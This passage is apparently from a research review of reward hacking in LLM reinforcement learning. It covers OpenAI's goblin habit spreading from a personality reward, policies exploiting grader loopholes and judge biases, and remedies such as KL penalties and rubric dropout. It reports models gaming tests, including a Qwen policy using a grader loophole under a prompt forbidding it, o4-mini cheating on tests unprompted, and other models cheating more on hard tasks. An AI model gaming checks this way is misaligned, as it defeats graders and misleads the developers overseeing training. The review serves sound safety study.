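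The spread was much less even in the released models. PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 737% under the Quirky personality and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. It also reports a 64% rise for the default personality, but published readings of the chart differ on that number. If the relative rise had been equal, mentions would have been about 40 times as common under every personality. The two sets of measurements aren't directly comparable, since one follows a model through training and the other compares two releases that may have differed in many ways. Still, the habit seems to have reached ordinary users in a weaker form, and mostly where the personality was already informal.

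*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread in small open models. The models learned the goblin habit through fine-tuning on example answers, without a reward, while a fixed system prompt described a character. One of these prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When trained under that prompt, the habit hardly spread to others, and the mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than the average under other prompts. Across three character prompts, the trained models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere.

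The result changed when the models had already learned the habit without any system prompt:

| Goblin mentions | Under the character prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Trained under the character prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Trained without a system prompt, then under the character prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the last row, training under one character's prompt raised mentions under other prompts by more than 20 points. This could help explain ChatGPT's behaviour, since ChatGPT also seems to have had some goblin habit before the Nerdy reward. But the background rate in the experiment was far higher than ChatGPT's could plausibly have been, and a habit learned by imitation may spread differently from one learned through reward.

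Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character that influences its answers under every prompt, and that training close to this default changes it and so changes behavior everywhere. They measured how far each training prompt moved the model's internal representation from its default state. Habits learned under more distant prompts stayed more confined, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models they tested.

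They also used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems, under a prompt asking for correct and efficient Python. The grader had a loophole that let it accept any solution that came with its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. After training, 49.8% of answers under that prompt used the loophole to get a wrong solution accepted, as did 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade reward hacking. So a rewarded behaviour can spread fully to conditions where nothing rewarded it. But this trick is useful on any problem with that grader, and the training prompt described a fairly ordinary assistant, so the result doesn't show how far a tic from a distinctive personality would spread.

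A targeted KL penalty stopped the spread by penalizing the policy for drifting from its original behaviour when no system prompt was present, while leaving it free to change under the training prompt. Hacking fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, including the training prompt, and the policy kept most of its accuracy gains. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the hacking but lost much of the improvement. In the fine-tuning experiments, a penalty similar to the targeted one cut Qwen3-4B's goblin mentions outside the training prompt from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed around 60%. Zhao and colleagues haven't tried this approach on a personality taught by a reward, which is the case OpenAI faced.

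Developers often want trained behaviour to spread. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), an agent learned under a long prompt to finish tasks without using more access than they required. It did so in 97.63% of test episodes with the full prompt and in 97.39% when a single line replaced it. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into ordinary reinforcement learning, and the traits generalized broadly. If a small share of the training can improve a model's general conduct, it can also spread a tic across the model's responses.

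### GPT-5.5 and the reused answers

GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers are excluded, although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward made mentions of goblins more common in the answers sampled during reinforcement learning. Some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them made the model more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

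As with bold type and lists in online training, each round builds on the last. Suppose a tic appears in 0.1% of answers and each round of training triples its rate. The third model would end at 2.7% if each model learned from its predecessor's answers and inherited its rate, but at only 0.3% if each started at 0.1%.

But OpenAI's evidence doesn't show whether the increase in GPT-5.5 came from the reused answers, the Nerdy reward itself, or both. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that training still used the reward. It could have, even if OpenAI later dropped the personality.

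Outsiders saw the increase too. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI's explanation, quotes the model-comparison site Arena, which had plotted creature words across GPT models and confirmed the pattern when no instruction suppressed them. The post's author then tried to elicit goblins directly and mostly failed. GPT-5.5 mentioned none in ten attempts when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The tests were too small to rule out a side effect of preference training, though the author took such results as evidence against one. If a word appears in one answer in 200, there is a 95% chance that it won't appear in a sample of ten. A company that monitors millions of conversations can detect a tic like this much more easily than someone running a handful of prompts before a launch.

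### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. If the people who had used it then got answers like everyone else's, this alone would have removed about two-thirds of goblin mentions, and mentions did fall in OpenAI's production data for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training examples containing creature words. Filtering needs some care because these words are sometimes relevant to the answer, as most of the model's mentions of frogs turned out to be.

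These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees testing it in Codex noticed that it mentioned goblins, OpenAI added an instruction that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and made an exception for creatures relevant to the request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people found this line soon after the model's release, and that OpenAI published its explanation the following week. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the habit can return when the line is removed. OpenAI supplied a command that removes it for users who like the goblins.

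Training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward would test the explanation most directly, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. It also reports no results from a model trained after the fixes. Its explanation is still better supported than the one it gave for the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI identified a particular signal, showed the direction of its bias, and tracked the habit during training.

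### How far the case bears on cheap judges

OpenAI doesn't disclose what kind of judge produced the Nerdy reward, or whether it was smaller than the policy. It also omits the average score advantage of creature answers, the weight of the Nerdy signal among the other rewards, and the share of answers that mentioned goblins at any point. The case therefore can't show whether a cheap judge is more prone to this fault than an expensive one, or how strong a preference has to be before training amplifies it.

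A more capable judge might have had the same problem. In the mathematics experiments, a better judge helped because it recognised more wrong answers, but a goblin metaphor isn't wrong in that sense. The Nerdy prompt called for playful language, and a careful reader comparing two answers might well have agreed that the one with the goblin was more playful. OpenAI writes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The fault was the repetition across conversations, which even a larger judge can't detect if it scores one answer at a time.

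## Which flaws a policy finds first

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward only after the habit had spread. Developers would rather know in advance, but a list of a judge's flaws doesn't show which ones training will amplify. In one 2026 experiment, researchers gave a judge a single known bias and recorded how long the policy took to exploit it. In another that year, researchers measured flaws that real judges already had and predicted which the policy would exploit first.

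### Planting one bias at a time

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). The reward for an answer is

J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b

J_unbiased is the clean score, between 0 and 1, that an LLM judge gives the answer against a rubric. A second judge checks only for one feature, and b is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The constant α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs, so an answer with a clean score of 0.4 earns 0.9 if it has the feature. The clean score also comes from a model, and when two of the paper's authors graded a sample of answers themselves, their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average.

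The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were the much larger Qwen3.5-27B. The tasks were VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics. On each task, separate runs gave the bonus for particular words or phrases, a warm closing tone, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed three-part format.

Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to when two measures reach their thresholds at the same time. The first is the average gap between the full reward and the clean score, with a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. This gap is α times the share of answers earning the bonus, so the thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% or 24% of answers. The second is how often fixed text-matching rules find the feature among answers with a reward of 0.99 or more, with a threshold of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. They smooth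 both measures over five steps, try all 12 combinations of thresholds, and use the most common onset step.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Score on the task's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
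| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |

In the other two runs, which rewarded tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, no hacking appeared before training ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features are so rare in answers to such prompts that the policy would have needed much longer to find them. This explanation fits the covariance rule, but they didn't test it by making the features more common.

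The last column gives scores on HealthBench itself and on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. All six hacked policies ended below those results, and four ended below the untrained model. Self-praise did the most damage on both tasks although the policy found it last, so a flaw found late can still be harmful. A general benchmark could also miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, the policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues think the benchmark's LLM judge may reward some of the hacks.

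### Discoverability and exploitability

Wang and colleagues call the speed with which a policy finds a bias its discoverability. They explain it by whether the feature goes along with good answers early in training, which they measure with an odds ratio:

OR = (odds of the feature among successful answers) / (odds of the feature among the others)

An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If 10% of successful answers and 17% of the others contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 0.11 and 0.20, and the odds ratio is about 0.54. If a feature's ratio is above 1, learning to give better answers tends to make the feature more common, even without the bonus. If the ratio is below 1, it tends to make the feature less common.

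Within each task, the features with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. If the order were random, this would happen in both tasks only one time in 36. But self-praise came last in both, so the tasks may not be independent evidence. The odds ratios also come from the first 60 steps of the biased runs, so a developer couldn't calculate them from an audit of the judge alone. For tone on HealthBench, the onset came only eight steps after those 60.

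The odds ratio seems too weak to explain the delays by itself. Under the covariance rule, a rare feature's early growth depends on how common it is and on its reward advantage, which is how much more reward answers with the feature receive than answers without it. Here the advantage is the 0.5 bonus plus any difference in clean score. If every successful answer scored 1 and every other answer 0, an odds ratio of 0.53 could lower the average clean score of self-praising answers by at most 0.16, leaving an advantage of at least 0.34. The advantage for the rewarded words on the same task would be at most 0.52. If both features started out equally common, self-praise would take roughly 1.5 times as long to spread, but it took four times as long. Self-praise was probably rarer to begin with, which the odds ratio does not measure.

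To test the effect of bias strength, Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Between the smallest and largest bonus, the onset moved from step 133 to step 70 for words on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for format on VerInstruct. They conclude that the link between odds ratio and onset holds at every strength, but their figures don't support this well. The format bias always had the later onset, yet it had the higher odds ratio at two of the three strengths, and at all three when the ratio was calculated from the first 30 steps. The difference in tasks may explain the reversal, but if so, odds ratios can't be compared across tasks.

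Exploitability is how fast a bias spreads once the policy has found it. In five of the six hacked runs, use of the feature surged within 100 steps of onset. The exception was format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. The rewarded words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps, depending on the bonus.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each pattern is to write. When they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words in 100% of 300 attempts, the tone in 98.7%, the self-praise in 95% and the format in 66%. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one slow run. A policy that fails in a third of its attempts would lose a third of the bonuses, which doesn't account for growth some 20 to 30 times slower. On an instruction-following task, a fixed three-part structure may also clash with what the user asked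 for.

The size of the bonus made almost no difference to how quickly the policy adopted the format, even though the largest bonus was more than three times the smallest. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the spread of scores, so once the bonus causes most of that spread, a larger bonus hardly changes the advantages.

### Exposure

The planted bonuses were the same size for every feature and were added whenever the second judge spotted the feature. A real judge's flaws raise scores less reliably. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the policy exploited a fine-tuned mathematics judge but not the original version, although the original also accepted many worthless answers when the researchers tested it directly. They guessed that their policy was too weak to exploit those flaws.

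Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from a simpler observation: training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They define a flaw's exposure as

exposure = N · p · FPR

where N is the number of answers sampled per training step. The propensity p is how often the starting policy writes that kind of answer, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the number of undeserved rewards to expect per step at the start of training.

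Their runs sampled 256 answers per step, eight for each of 32 problems. Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of worthless answer 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of them. The exposure is then 256 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 1.5. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a flaw whose exposure was below 1.92. If the policy starts writing such answers 2% of the time, the exposure rises to about 3.1, above that level, even though the judge hasn't changed.

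Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as stray symbols, random text and unsupported claims to be correct. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the seven judges had between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters. For each mathematics problem, the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. Before training, the researchers measured how often each judge accepted each kind of worthless answer on 471 problems.

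The policy naturally produced the 14 kinds of answers far too rarely for the experiment. They made up only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the combined exposure would be below 0.03.

So they raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless ones. Each kind of worthless answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated these doses so that every kind received each dose once. A given judge accepts each kind at the same rate whichever version produced it, so if the versions exploit different flaws, the propensities must be the cause.

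Lyu and colleagues carried out 36 main runs of 300 steps each, including three controls without worthless answers in the fine-tuning data. Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 separate problems twice. They counted a flaw as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind rose at least five percentage points above their starting share and stayed there for two checks in a row.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of these runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The first flaw also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had neither. No policy exploited a flaw in the control runs. The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent tests would.

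Exposure also predicted the timing. In the runs with exploitation, the step at which it began was roughly

t = 281 / exposure^1.03

so doubling the exposure about halves the wait. This makes sense if the policy needs a more or less fixed number of undeserved rewards before a flaw takes off. In practice it had collected between 234 and 804. The flaw in the example, with an exposure of 3.1, would take off around step 90.

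The cutoff of 1.92 is less certain than the ranking because it is only the lowest value among 14 cases of exploitation. The formula predicts exploitation of a flaw with an exposure of 1.5 at about step 180, well within a 300-step run. But it can't show whether the policy would exploit such a flaw at all, because Lyu and colleagues fitted it only to runs in which exploitation happened. In one run, the policy didn't exploit a flaw with an exposure of 2.74, which is above the cutoff.

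### Separating the two factors

In the main runs, worthless answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is a lot. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two kinds of worthless answer, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one kind had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. They recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair:

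| Judge | Exploited first: propensity, acceptance, exposure | Other kind: propensity, acceptance, exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 2.1%, 61%, 3.3 | 0.6%, 90%, 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.5%, 69%, 4.3 | 0.7%, 86%, 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 1.4%, 90%, 3.2 | 1.9%, 30%, 1.4 |

In the first two rows, auditing the judge alone would have identified the wrong flaw. In the third, counting what the policy writes would have identified the wrong one. Exposure identified the right flaw in all six runs, and each flaw began to increase rapidly within the predicted range of steps, though earlier than the formula's best estimate. These cases were fairly clear-cut because the researchers trained only policies for which the leading flaw had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the next. They had dropped an earlier pair because its prediction wasn't stable enough.

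A small share of bad examples can realistically seed a flaw. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini generated examples of solving number puzzles in code. In about 1.2% of the examples kept for fine-tuning, it had cheated on the tests without being asked to. Six of eight open models didn't learn to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's examples, some of the six did, and two of them reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training, though Llama 3.1 8B still didn't cheat. A program gave the reward instead of an LLM judge, so the result supports the role of propensity but not the full formula.

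### A more accurate judge that the policy exploited more

Lyu and colleagues also included the two judges from the puzzle. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge was right 97.9% of the time and the original 93.3%, with correct and wrong answers weighted equally. But the fine-tuned judge accepted two kinds of worthless answer on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the original in one run, the only one in which the original's highest exposure was above 1.92.

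The accuracy test did not detect the difference because the policy's ordinary wrong answers almost never look like the worthless ones. This probably explains the earlier puzzle too, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* used a different, 7-billion-parameter policy, and nobody measured its propensities.

A judge's size was also a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. The smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, accepted no kind of worthless response on more than 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. The 35-billion-parameter judge rejected nearly all worthless responses except one kind, which it accepted on 85% of problems. The policy exploited that flaw once seeding had made such responses common enough.

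### Why the policy exploited only hard problems

All the exploitation happened on problems that the untrained policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easier problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, flaws with exposures up to 9.4 didn't spread.

The reason lies in how GRPO compares answers. Let q be the share of answers in a group of eight that the judge accepts. An accepted answer then gets an advantage of

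A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If a worthless answer is the only one of eight accepted (q = 1/8), its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge also accepts five genuine solutions (q = 6/8), the advantage drops to 0.54. In the first ten steps, the judges with serious flaws accepted 19% to 23% of answers on the hard problems and 61% to 67% on the easy ones. An accepted worthless answer therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

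That comparison leaves out the worthless answers that the judge rejects, which training makes less likely. Averaged over both outcomes, a flaw's advantage is proportional to

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

so the flaw gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. Take a kind of answer with a false-positive rate of 61%. When the judge accepts 21% of all answers, its average advantage is about +0.9. When the judge accepts 64%, the average advantage is slightly negative, and training makes this kind of answer rarer. This explains better than the factor of 2.6 why nothing spread on the easy problems.

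Lyu and colleagues multiplied this expression by propensity to get a second score, which also ranked every first-exploited flaw correctly in the main runs and in the six two-flaw runs. They compared the scores by AUC, here the probability that a score ranks a flaw the policy exploited above one it didn't. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, the second score had an AUC of 0.993, exposure 0.974 and the false-positive rate alone 0.937. The judges' ordinary accuracy had an AUC of only 0.379, worse than guessing. Exposure is therefore slightly better than the false-positive rate at predicting whether a flaw will be exploited at all, and much better at predicting which flaw will be exploited first.

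The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty wasn't the only thing that varied. But other researchers have seen similar patterns in models that had already finished training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested cheated more often in games as the games got harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on standard tasks but cheated on 1.8% of harder variants. These models may cheat more on hard tasks because they have fewer honest ways to succeed. That mechanism is different from GRPO's division by the spread, but both would favour cheating on hard tasks.

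### Later takeovers

Exposure is measured before training, so it can't predict everything that happens later. In four of the two-flaw runs, the kind of flaw the judge accepted less readily came first. In three of those four, the other kind took off 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300, even though its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46.

The same comparison with the group average explains why. At first the judge accepts about a fifth of all answers, so a flaw accepted 69% of the time scores far above average. Once that flaw fills most of each group, the average acceptance approaches 69% and the flaw loses its advantage. A different flaw accepted 86% of the time still scores above the average. In all six runs with a second takeover, including two of the main runs, the later flaw had the higher false-positive rate.

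This can happen only while the policy still produces the other kind of answer. In the fourth run, the policy had already stopped producing the kind that the judge accepted more readily, and the first flaw remained.

This also limits what a patch can do. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer. In two runs, the rule blocked the flaw that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy then exploited a different flaw, 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In the other two runs, the rule blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same flaw first as before. Exposure correctly predicted three of the four outcomes, while the false-positive rate predicted none. In the fourth, the flaw that exposure predicted had a false-positive rate of 30%, barely above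 the judge's average acceptance rate of 26%, so it had almost no advantage.

### Fitting the two accounts together

The two papers measure different things, but the covariance rule describes both in terms of a trait's frequency and its reward advantage. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the answers have no quality of their own, so the advantage is the false-positive rate minus the average acceptance rate. In CHERRL, the advantage is the bonus plus any difference in quality associated with the feature, and the odds ratio roughly measures that difference. A natural next step would be to measure how often each CHERRL feature occurs before training and check whether the odds ratio still predicts the onset after accounting for frequency.

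The same reasoning may explain why Haosen Wang's policies learned fluent wrong solutions and no odd strings. If accepted wrong answers make up nearly a fifth of the samples, as they did early on with one judge, a batch of 256 contains around 50 undeserved rewards, far more than any of the 14 worthless kinds could produce at its natural rate. Goblin metaphors in playful answers should also spread early by both accounts, since the model already used them occasionally and they suited the task.

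Starting frequency is a poorer guide to when cheating takes hold if the training set-ups differ. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 runs on programming problems with loopholes in the tests, and defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers cheated. A policy that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. Sampling more answers per problem could make onset earlier, as exposure would predict, because N is larger. Starting with easy problems also made onset earlier than many other orders did, perhaps because the hard problems were then concentrated late in training, when few honest answers competed with the cheats.

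Deng and colleagues used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to choose problem orders that delayed the onset of reward hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four ordinary orders. In one of their environments, faulty programs that happened to pass the visible tests were common at the start. Programs with hard-coded expected outputs were much rarer but came to dominate. A policy can probably repeat hard-coding on new problems more easily than it can repeat a lucky bug.

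Whether a flaw can carry over to other prompts may matter as much as how often it occurs. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that when a judge wrongly accepted a single factual answer, the policy mostly memorised that answer for that question only. The effects of the judge's preferences about the form of an answer, and of its tendency to reject answers about a whole category, spread to new questions. Counting how often a flaw occurs treats all answers of one kind as interchangeable, which works for a stray symbol that can be added to any answer but not for a wrong date that fits only one question.

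Both main experiments used a single small policy, with 4 billion parameters in CHERRL and 1.5 billion in Lyu and colleagues' runs. The policies exploited flaws that researchers had planted in the judge or made more common in the policy. Measuring exposure also requires someone to name the kinds of answer to look for, and a larger policy may find others. Very rare kinds are also hard to measure. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for each version of the policy and type of problem, enough to detect any flaw likely to come first in a run of 300 steps, but a longer run gives rarer flaws time to become more common. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate the frequency of rare exploits early in training, but its estimates are orders of magnitude too low. A policy that can work out what its judge rewards may not need to find a flaw by chance, in which case its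 starting propensity would be a poor predictor of the risk.

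## Graders that give credit too easily

Exposure covers only one kind of mistake, giving credit to an answer that doesn't deserve it. Judges also reject good answers, and an overall accuracy figure combines the two. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of these errors and found that LLM judges mostly err by accepting bad answers, while programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting good ones. In one comparison on mathematics problems, an LLM judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects) of 16.2%. A rule-based program had rates of zero and 10.4%. A developer who replaces such a program with an LLM judge therefore changes which kind of error is more common, as well as the number of errors.

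### A weak grader and a strong one

For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions against two rubric graders, keeping everything else the same. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the gold standard. Before training, the researchers compared several graders' verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The percentages are shares of all criteria:

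| Grader | Subject | Agrees with panel | Credit the panel denies | Denies credit the panel gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

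The weak grader's extra errors tend to give undeserved credit, especially in science, where undeserved credit accounts for 14.3 of the 16.3 points by which the weak grader trails the strong one. Because the weak grader makes more errors and also favours undeserved credit more, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their direction.

Under the weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points in medicine, as it did for the larger policies, and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend.

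HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, provides an outside check on the medical runs. The policy trained against the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the weak grader's own score kept rising until the end of training or close to it. The policy trained against the strong grader was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Each of these results comes from a single run.

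The researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write ten answers per prompt, and measure how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

Δ = average of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt, rubric)]

with the logarithms averaged per token. A value near zero means the policy already writes, without seeing the rubric, much as it would if it could see it. Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and level off will correlate well anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. These fell within 100 steps of each other in every run, which is a wide margin if the best checkpoint is around step 200.

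### How answers earned undeserved credit

GPT-5.4 described the structural reason for each of 53,447 cases in which the grader wrongly gave credit, and the researchers grouped the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a criterion might ask for a drug and its dose, but the answer names only the drug. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer never stated. In the other 29.4%, it matched the answer to the criterion too loosely, most often by accepting any text on the right topic.

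These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits. So the policy seems to have caused more of the errors the grader already made, as in Haosen Wang's mathematics runs, without finding a new way to exploit it. Splitting compound criteria into single ones might remove the largest group of errors, but the study didn't test this.

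### What the rubric leaves out

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. A panel of three models compared answers from the untrained model with answers from the policy trained on medical questions against the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

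The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Those criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the grader to check whether a claim is true, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. With those weights, the gain adds about 13 points of reward and the loss subtracts about 0.2. So longer answers with more claims get more reward, even if some of the claims are false.

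This evidence is correlational, and judges without a rubric have their own biases. They may be biased against long answers, which would explain the drop in conciseness but less easily the drop in factual correctness. Switching from the weak grader to the strong one helped here too, cutting the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Reducing the remaining loss probably requires different criteria.

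### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a cheap remedy for exploitation of the grader. At each training step, the software ignores a random share f of a rubric's criteria and scores all answers to the same prompt on the rest. Suppose an answer leads its group by the sum of w_k·δ_k, where w_k is a criterion's weight and δ_k is the answer's result on it minus the group average. If each criterion drops out independently, the lead has

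mean = (1 − f) · Σ w_k·δ_k

variance = f(1 − f) · Σ w_k²·δ_k²

The mean reward shrinks by the same factor for every answer, and GRPO removes that factor when it divides by the spread, so only the variance matters. For example, two answers might each lead by 4 points on the full rubric, one through a single criterion of weight 4 and the other through four criteria of weight 1. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 on average, but the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

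In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained against GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold standard. Without dropout of grading criteria, the gold score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the gold score was 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with about half the criteria dropped. On ResearchQA, a test of answers to research questions, the average was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it.

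Dropout mostly slowed the decline. Peak scores barely changed on HealthBench-Hard, and the ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, as did giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differ. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric can keep rewarding the same trick. None of this helps with omissions, because removing criteria can't add a missing penalty.

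GPT-4o-mini again erred mostly by giving too much credit. On the final answers, it wrongly withheld credit on at most 3.1% of criteria, so excess credit accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two judges.

### An exact checker made worse on purpose

The rubric studies depend on a panel or a stronger judge, either of which may be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true reward. In the task, access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The model explains a decision by citing the features behind it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program can find every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other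 features are, but would not if any feature were removed from the set.

Apart from penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, the true reward is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

The precision P is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. The recall R is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. Suppose a decision has a single minimal reason with three features. An explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. One that cites those three and five others has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55.

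Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this checker in seven ways. One version checked only whether the explanation named the right decision (outcome-only). Another checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision (sufficiency), and a third measured recall without precision. Of the other four, one misread each feature at random, one treated similar features as the same, one used a rule set with one rule missing, and one used an LLM to decide which features the explanation cited.

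They audited the checkers on prewritten explanations. The selection error is the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, counting ties as half. If explanations were simply right or wrong, this would be one minus the AUC that Haosen Wang used. The signed gap is the checker's average score minus the average true reward, so it is positive for optimistic checkers and negative for pessimistic ones.

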